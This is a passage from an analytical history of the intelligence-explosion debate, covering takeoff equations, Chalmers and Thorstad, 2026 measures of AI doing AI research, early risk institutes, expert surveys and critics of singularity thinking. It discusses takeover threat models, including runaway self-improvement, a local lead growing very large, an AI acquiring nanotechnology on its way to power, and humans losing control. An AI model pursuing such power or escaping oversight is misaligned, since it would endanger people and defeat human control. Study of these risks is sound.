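I = [1 + (1 − a)kt]^(1/(1 − a))

and if *a* is 1, I = e^(kt). With k = 0.1, progress starts at 10% a year in every case.

| a | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | A thousandfold increase takes |
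|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 612 years |
| 0.9 | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 50 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 19 years |

Each doubling takes longer than the last when *a* is below 1 and less time when it is above 1. At 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after 20 years. The early figures are quite close together, so observers would find it hard to tell from the first doubling whether *a* was above or below 1. A value above 1 doesn't by itself make a takeoff sudden, since at 1.1 each doubling is only 7% quicker than the one before.

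The same equation can describe a race between two projects that share no discoveries, where one starts 10% ahead. After 19 years, the leader is 5% ahead if *a* is 0.5, still 10% ahead if it is 1, and about 200 times as capable if it is 1.5. But if each project draws on a common pool of everyone's discoveries, both gain the same amount and the percentage lead shrinks, whatever *a* is.

Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires *a* to stay well above 1 and discoveries to stay mostly inside the project. Hanson could accept rapid growth for the world as a whole and still deny the second condition. In his economic history, *a* equals 1 and *k* jumps about a hundredfold on a few rare occasions.

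### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that opponents could say which part they rejected. His premises are:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but put the chance of it by 2100 above one half. He thought software was the bottleneck and hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

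For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on building AI by what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Programming and learning algorithms usually qualify. Reproduction does not, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation alone doesn't qualify either, because a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain still has ordinary intelligence.

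The third premise relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if each gain is half the one before, so that 10% is followed by 5% and then 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

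Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He kept the definition narrow because the claim that "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it" would have almost no content. Diminishing returns don't count as a defeater, because they would mean the machines lacked that ability.

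He thought the most likely defeater was the motives of people or machines. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, however, the consensus was that the United States would not block such research, for fear that a foreign power would succeed first.

Chalmers also pointed out that machines could become ever better at programming without becoming better at winning wars or making peace. An explosion in one self-reinforcing ability matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities improve with it.

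Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis briefly, pointing out that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for one to design a computer and the other to design nothing important. The journal published 26 responses to his article. In his 2012 reply, he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the thesis, which he considered the most promising place to attack.

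### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacked it there. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objected to the growth that is supposed to follow. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt:

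- A claim this far outside experience needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent so much more.
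- One bottleneck can hold up everything. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't touch the rest, the whole becomes only ten times as fast.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance rises more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing produced roughly linear gains.

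He also thought the Turing example was badly chosen, because it came from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and because it didn't distinguish intelligence from skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

This is a fair criticism of Chalmers, who needed returns to hold up over many generations and offered one favourable example. The fifth reason is less secure. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had warned that changing the scale for intelligence can make the argument succeed or fail. In the equation above, *a* has no definite value until somebody specifies what *I* measures, and the most useful choice is how fast a machine does research.

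The second reason looks decisive but isn't. Economists often write the growth of a technology *A* as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where *L* is the amount of research labour, λ is how much extra labour helps and β is how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the growth rate falls, as Thorstad says. But suppose that AI does all the research and the amount of it rises in proportion to *A*. Then

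dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

and growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. If β is 0.5, doubling the technology multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. If λ is 0.7, doubling the labour multiplies it by 1.62, and the product is about 1.15. If λ is only 0.4, the product is 0.93 and growth slowly fizzles out. Both cases have diminishing returns. What matters is whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and Thorstad's drug companies can't settle that, because new drugs do not discover drugs.

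Thorstad wanted defenders of the explosion hypothesis to show that diminishing returns could be overcome, though he didn't claim that such returns rule out an explosion. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author tried to show this in their reply, *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separated a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argued that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. They also developed a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

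Readers of a draft questioned whether adding copies of an AI has the same effect as adding human researchers. One author imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. A laboratory has to accept weaker candidates as it hires more people, but a second Ava would be as good as the first and could retrain in another subject. A critic agreed about the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots. In the equation, this is a dispute about λ. Copies might well give high returns on tasks that people can divide up and check, and much lower returns when the whole field is stuck on a wrong idea.

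*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the intermediate position that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change what AI can do quickly enough to matter for safety. This seems reasonable given the table, because a system that improves tenfold in a few years and then slows down could do a great deal of harm even if *a* never stayed above 1 for long.

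### The feedback loop in 2026

In 2008 nobody could measure any of this, because AI contributed almost nothing to AI research. In September 2026, however, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is based on a scale that Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, which runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no human involved. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time.

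Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that no standard method exists and that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The exact percentage therefore deserves little trust, but a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to dismiss.

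The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If an AI did 26% of a project's labour instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because agents may be doing work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Spending figures have the same limitation. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced a chart of spending on coding agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to a new model. Researchers evidently found the agents worth using, but the chart doesn't show how much sooner they finished their work.

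The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, so review is already a bottleneck. This is an example of Thorstad's third objection, though a company may find ways to automate review as well. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) takes literally the common complaint that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit of research. A robot that reaches only the lower branches speeds up the harvest at first, but people still have to climb for the rest. An early burst of progress is therefore poor evidence of a high *a*.

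The most direct estimate comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask by what percentage the rate of progress in AI algorithms rises when the algorithms improve by 1%, with human labour and training computers held fixed. This percentage is equivalent to *a*. They split it into two loops. In the first, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find further algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. If they were 0.3 and 0.6, for example, growth would gradually slow unless companies added people or chips. In most industries, the strength of the first loop alone is well below 1.

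They then made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, but a self-sustaining acceleration needs about four times.

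On this evidence, *a* is still below 1. But the estimate relies on what engineers say about their own productivity, and the 9% is an average over a period in which the figure has been rising. METR (2026), the research organisation where the paper's lead author works, called the calculation "very loose" in a note on an earlier version. The least certain part of the estimate is how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, the question Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. Shortages of data, experiments or computing power might stop an acceleration, but METR did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

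Such an acceleration will be hard to recognise from outside, because companies are buying more computers at the same time. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it more than triples each year. If AI improves faster under those conditions, the cause may be increased spending. Estimating *a* requires knowing how much progress would have continued if chips and staff had stayed the same, and the companies hold most of that information.

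Very little has been added to the dispute since. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) reported on 17 October that the investor Ben Horowitz saw four conditions that had yet to be met before models could build improved successors. His view agrees with Cunningham and colleagues, but it is an opinion unsupported by measurements.

None of these measurements tests whether a takeoff would be local. In the summer of 2026, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI relied heavily on AI agents, so, as Hanson expected, no single project had the technology to itself. That would be less reassuring if *a* rose well above 1, because a lead of a few months could then grow very large, particularly if the companies stopped selling their best models and kept them for their own research.

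## Institutes, expert surveys and the response of AI researchers, 2005 to 2012

In November 2006 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Bostrom directed at Oxford, started *Overcoming Bias*, the blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008. Hanson was one of the institute's research associates. In the 1990s people had argued about superintelligence mostly on mailing lists and in popular books. By 2009 the subject had paid researchers and an annual conference, and the main professional association of AI researchers had convened a panel to look into it, though the panel was not persuaded.

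### Who paid

Bostrom founded the Oxford institute in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg, one of its longest-serving members, gives much of the credit to James Martin, a wealthy author and computing consultant, in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Martin's new school at Oxford gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £190,000 a year.

In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills and felt pressure to write papers other academics would recognise. Their early publications are therefore a poor guide to what worried them most.

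The Singularity Institute in California relied on private donors and reached a much larger audience. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, reported that more than 800 people came to the fourth, in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. If everyone paid full price, the tickets brought in about $400,000 before expenses, more than Martin's money gave the Oxford institute in an average year. Kurzweil and Chalmers spoke, as did the founder of a search engine and an expert on ageing. The singularity evidently excited many people, but the attendance figure doesn't show how many of them were worried about it.

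Two smaller organisations dealt with particular technologies. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study what would happen if molecular nanotechnology arrived quickly. Eric Klien's Lifeboat Foundation recruited a long list of advisers and proposed a separate "shield" against each danger, much like the defences against replicators that Joy had considered and rejected.

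### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks. The term is broader than "existential risk" because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover. The organisers passed round an informal questionnaire asking how likely various disasters were before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

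| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
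| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The total is roughly consistent with the parts. Nuclear wars are already included in "all wars", so one can leave them out and treat the other seven causes as independent:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 16%

Getting from there to 19% takes a further 4% or so from dangers that weren't on the list, such as climate change and asteroids.

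Unusually, the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill a billion people was the same as the median for AI killing everyone. For nuclear war, the median for extinction was a tenth of the median for a billion deaths. The AI figures fit the argument Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making that a machine powerful enough to kill a billion people would have little reason to stop there. But each median comes from a separate question, so there may have been no participant who thought the two AI outcomes equally likely.

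The sample limits what anyone can conclude. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't report how many people replied. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, organised by an institute that took AI seriously, with Yudkowsky among the speakers. They probably knew more than most people about some of the eight risks, but nobody is an expert on all of them.

The published medians may also be too high because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which, they warned, might have meant zero. If there was one such blank for every two published answers, the true median would fall to about the lower quartile of the published answers. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey is better evidence of what the respondents thought than of the actual risks.

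The participants also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology, AI and cognitive enhancement, while others wanted crash programmes to develop these technologies so that the right people would get them first.

### Nanotechnology loses its lead

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of extinction and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In the 2008 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% for each, although nanotechnology was rated much more likely to cause smaller disasters. Comparing one philosopher's ranking with the medians of a whole conference doesn't establish a trend, but other evidence also suggests that concern about superintelligence was growing relative to nanotechnology.

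The book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, came out the same year. Beard and Torres note that its main parts cover risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI appeared under unintended consequences, and Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology appeared under hostile acts.

Specialists had since played down Joy's fear of a nanotechnology accident. In 2004 Drexler and Phoenix argued that tiny factories would not need parts that could survive and copy themselves in the wild, and that deliberate misuse was the greater concern. Participants at the Oxford conference seem to have agreed, since they thought nanotechnological weapons were ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction.

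Bostrom (2009) still listed engineered viruses, nanotechnological weapons and superintelligent machines together as examples of the century's most severe risks. That year he began a book about existential risk. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI got "out of hand" and eventually became its own book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute's work on human enhancement was winding down by 2010. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on AI safety. Because these decisions cost money, they are better evidence of a change in priorities than the survey.

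Nobody had shown in the meantime that nanotechnological weapons were impossible, and the breakthroughs that made neural networks famous began only in 2012. According to Sandberg, the institute turned to AI because the problem proved deeper than its members had expected. The logic of the argument probably also contributed, since in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario an AI invents nanotechnology on its way to power. Anyone convinced by this could concentrate on AI, because a bad AI wouldn't need people to build replicators and a good one might provide the defence against them.

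### A special issue for engineers

*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional association of engineers, devoted most of its June 2008 issue to the singularity. Its editor, Glenn Zorpette, set the tone in the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*. He complained of a "drumbeat" of credulous articles in the science press and wrote that "we all know" Kurzweil was wrong to think that some people now alive would live indefinitely. He objected to loose extrapolation, a poor grasp of neuroscience, and forecasts whose dates fell within the forecasters' own lifetimes.

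Zorpette had mostly invited people who were not on record as accepting or rejecting the idea, and they were less dismissive than he was. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks were all confident that machines would one day be conscious, but doubted that anyone alive in 2008 would be able to upload their mind. The science writer John Horgan, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, thought the brain far too complex for anyone to replicate in a computer soon. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the story of the singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. Hanson wrote about the economics, and Vinge wrote the closing piece.

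Much of this was about consciousness and living for ever, which Good's argument doesn't need. Zorpette mentioned the possibility that machines might prey on humanity, but only as something that science-fiction writers had imagined. An engineer could have agreed with his whole introduction and still had no answer to Yudkowsky or Omohundro. (Since Kurzweil had put so much emphasis on immortality himself, it's hard to blame the editor for responding to it.)

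Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* lists *IEEE Spectrum*, *Rolling Stone* and official US government reports among the places these ideas had reached. The *IEEE Spectrum* special issue was hostile, so it suggests that the ideas had become prominent, but not that engineers believed them.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's work on self-driving cars; Barbara Grosz; Margaret Boden; and Andrew Ng. None of the members listed was from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

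After months of discussion by email and phone, nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The chairs meant the location to recall the 1975 meeting there, at which biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA. But they also stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their research and at a time of very rapid progress, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

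*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report published that August, summarised the panel's results. One group of panellists had considered radical outcomes, a second short-term problems, and a third ethics and law. The members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group on radical outcomes suggested telling the public that these had a "low likelihood" and explaining why scientists were comfortable about them.

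The interim report barely explains why the panel's members were comfortable. Its clearest evidence is the slow pace of progress, which is a reason to expect human-level AI later but not a reason to think it would be safe. It also describes the worries as those of lay people, science-fiction authors and futurists, and Kurzweil is the only futurist it names. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but Horvitz and Selman didn't say which step of the argument the members rejected.

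The panel's members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to minimise unexpected behaviour. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, to learn how likely and how dangerous each would be. This fits awkwardly with the plan to reassure the public, because it is hard to know that an intelligence explosion is unlikely before defining it.

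On short-term problems, the panellists recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, and on ways for machines and people to hand tasks back and forth. They also warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build viruses and worms that could learn and reason, and wanted researchers to prepare before there was evidence that anyone was trying. The group on ethics and law considered who would be liable for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and how machines that imitate emotions would affect the people who use them.

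Six members of the AAAI study presented its findings to AI researchers in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, at the session announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later the *New York Times* covered the study under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was close to the opposite of the message the group on radical outcomes wanted to convey.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk some years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members had found them too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. The philosophers at Oxford had turned to AI earlier, because of an argument rather than results.

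Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a new Stanford project to the panel. The university planned a series of studies of AI and its effects that would continue for a century.

### Early surveys on timing

The AAAI panel gave no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Several people had begun to run surveys on the question, and their results differed greatly.

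| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Unknown number of participants | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never |
| Bruce Klein's online poll, 2007 | 888 people | Most expected AI to surpass human intelligence within about 50 years |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 participants | Passing the Turing test: 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 participants | Human-level AI: 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2150 |

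The surveys' questions differ almost as much as their answers. The organisers of AI@50 asked when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports the suspicion that some respondents took this to include consciousness, and that many respondents were students.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) described a survey of attendees at AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people at such a conference probably expect human-level AI much sooner than other AI researchers do, since few people spend their careers on something they expect to take centuries.

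The 21 participants also considered what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. (Because of a typing error, some were asked about $1 billion.) The funding moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Many of them thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, a view closer to McCarthy's than to Moravec's. They would have gained from the money, so their doubts about its effect were probably sincere.

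In the magazine summary *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote that their results broadly agreed with the AI@50 and Klein surveys, and that expecting human-level AI around the middle of the century was no longer a fringe belief. The AI@50 result doesn't support this, because 82% of the people there chose "more than 50 years" or "never".

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked a clearer question at the Oxford conference. By human-level AI they meant a machine able to take over almost any mental work that people do, even work that calls for social skills, common sense or creativity in science. Thirty-five people replied, about 41% of those attending, and 16 of them worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering. The middle half of respondents put the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2080. Two thought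 it would never happen. Asked what milestone would mean that human-level AI was less than five years away, respondents suggested an AI with the intelligence of a rat, a monkey or a toddler, one that could win an Oxford Union debate, and one that could do AI research as well as a person.

One survey question asked whether IBM's Watson would win its upcoming match against the greatest champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The median respondent gave it a 64.5% chance, and it won the following month. A single correct forecast, made with mild confidence, is almost no evidence of how reliable forecasts for 2050 are.

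Sandberg and Bostrom again called their survey an informal poll of a self-selected group. The answers in the four surveys seem to have depended heavily on who was asked. None of the four sampled AI researchers in general, but better surveys came later.

The surveys also asked about consequences, and some of the respondents were trying to build the technology. At AGI-09, four of the 21 put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, regardless of who built the first machine to pass the Turing test. At Oxford, opinion was divided between extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, with many individuals giving high probabilities to both. The answers from these small groups don't show that the AAAI panel was wrong, but they do show that the concern was not confined to lay people and novelists.

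### What became of the institutes

At the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name and the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a Californian venture that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about fast-moving technologies. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concentrated on mathematical research. The change of name separated people who looked forward to the singularity from those who feared it, after years in which they had appeared together at events.

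Similar work began at Cambridge in 2012 with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became its first executive director.

After the success of *Superintelligence*, money was no longer the Oxford institute's main problem. Open Philanthropy granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, ten times what Martin's school had provided in its first seven years. Its staff peaked at about 40 just before the pandemic. But much of the second grant went unspent, because the university's Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring and from 2020 froze both hiring and fundraising. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation" by the faculty's bureaucracy, and reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg was an insider, and the faculty would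 presumably describe the conflict differently.

The Future of Humanity Institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

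## Criticism of the reasoning, the faith and the politics

Modis, Allen and Greaves attacked Kurzweil's forecast, and Thorstad attacked the idea of runaway self-improvement. Other critics objected to the whole enterprise. Some said its proponents reason from guesses as if they were facts, some said it is a religion, and some said it promotes the values of a small and wealthy group. Such a criticism might weaken the forecast that superintelligence is coming, the claim that it would be dangerous, or the priority people give it over other problems, and one can reject any of these while keeping the others.

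### The "if" that disappears

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described how people who write about the ethics of new technology often begin with something that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now. For example, they argue that if scientists can stop ageing, then anyone who opposes the research is letting patients die. The first half of that sentence is a guess, but people move straight to arguing about how to respond.

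One of his examples came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, about four years later. According to the minutes, similar progress might let patients communicate as fast as ordinary speech by 2020. At eight bits a letter, speech at 150 words a minute is roughly 7,200 bits a minute.

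- If the speed keeps multiplying by 20 every four years, patients reach 7,200 bits a minute in about 2013.
- If it keeps rising by the same 9.5 bits a year, they reach only about 173 bits, or 22 letters a minute, by 2020.

The date in the minutes fits neither calculation, so it depends on another curve that nobody stated. Nordmann complained about this kind of reasoning, in which people discuss the "then" at length but hardly examine the "if".

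Nordmann thought Bostrom did the same with AI. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of moving from "nobody can be sure" to "both are equally likely", and compared this with creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't offer absolute proof. The comparison is a little unfair, since Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility. But Nordmann was right that nobody needs to spend time on a bare possibility until somebody gives a reason to think it likely. He pointed out that with global warming, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

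Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource. He thought that imaginary mind-reading machines distracted people from deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' movements and moods.

Defenders of speculative ethics replied that Nordmann's restrictions would leave scientists without ethical guidance. They also argued that severity matters as well as likelihood. On an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a problem with a 5% chance of happening deserves five times as much concern as a certain one if it would be 100 times as bad. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban speculation, but it depends on the 5% estimate, and Nordmann objected that people have no basis for such numbers. Grunwald, who also writes on the ethics of technology, took a middle position. He thought that speculation has a place if those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they rely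 on, but that it is exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics.

Nordmann's main subject was human enhancement, and his advice works less well for dangerous AI. He approved of ethicists who had waited for nanotechnology to produce a real problem and eventually found one in the toxicity of tiny particles. Waiting is sensible when the first harms are small enough to learn from, but it would be a serious mistake if Yudkowsky was right that the first failure might be the last. Nordmann's criticism weakens the forecast and any priority that depends on it, but it does not address how a superintelligent machine would behave if somebody built one.

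### Lanier's six beliefs

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, had spent twenty years among people who expected computers to transform everything. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) called their creed "cybernetic totalism" and listed six beliefs. They included the beliefs that people are only patterns of information, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity. The sixth was that computers would soon overwhelm people and change life on Earth, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world.

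He wanted readers to judge his case against the sixth belief separately from his views on the other five. He thought believers had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which break for reasons engineers can't always find and are hard to improve because they are locked into old designs. Before machines could design their successors, he argued, people would have to write the software to start the process, and they had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He said believers therefore hoped that computers would somehow become smart on their own, through evolution rather than programming.

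Lanier's objection to the forecast was strong in 2000. It is weaker now because most of what a modern AI does comes from training rather than from instructions written by programmers, which is close to the hope he was mocking.

Lanier's point about the Turing test has held up better. He observed that when a machine passes the test, the machine may have become more intelligent or the judge may have become less so. His example was Americans who borrow money they don't need so that simple computer programs will give them a better credit rating. People can hand their decisions to bad software as easily as to brilliant software, so somebody who worries only about very capable machines could miss this danger.

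Some of Lanier's targets conceded points. In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with at least one objection, the one about subjective experience. Sandberg, a transhumanist, found some of the points "rather tonic". In a post to the Extropians' mailing list, *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, he admitted that there was a lot of badly thought-out writing about the technological end of the world, and that he was responsible for some of it.

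### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison with religion in more detail, setting the books of Moravec and Kurzweil beside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in a flawed world and a weak body. They expect a break in history, after which they will live in a new world with better bodies, or with none. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson similarly wrote that Kurzweil expected technology to achieve "the dreams of the ancient religions", though he found Kurzweil a humane idealist and not a fanatic.

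The resemblance is real, but a belief can have a suspicious origin and still be true. The origin matters most when somebody offers the belief itself as evidence. Suppose that people who long for immortality would predict a singularity nine times out of ten, whether or not one was coming. By Bayes' theorem, their prediction then leaves the odds where they were:

odds afterwards = odds before × (0.9 / 0.9)

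Wishful thinking among forecasters of the singularity is a good reason to ignore their confidence and look at their arguments, but it isn't a reason to believe the singularity won't happen. If they would predict it nine times out of ten when it was coming and six times out of ten when it wasn't, their prediction would raise the odds by half. If they would predict it equally often either way, the odds would stay the same.

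The origin of a belief can also help to explain a gap in an argument. Nothing in Kurzweil's calculations singles out 2045, so it is reasonable to wonder whether hope helped him choose it. (He would be 97 that year. Aaronson mentions that he takes hundreds of supplements a day.)

The comparison with religion explains hopes for AI better than fears of it. A wish for heaven might lead someone to expect superintelligence to abolish death, but it doesn't easily explain why Yudkowsky concluded that his own plan would have killed everyone. Religious prophecies also include destruction, but believers usually survive it. The charge of religiosity is therefore mainly a reason to distrust hopeful forecasts with convenient dates.

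### Vinge imagines that he was wrong

People who hold a belief purely on faith will have trouble describing a world in which it is false. In 1993, Vinge tried to describe a future without the singularity, and he tried again at greater length in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He still thought the singularity was the most likely outcome apart from catastrophe, but he imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where it was.

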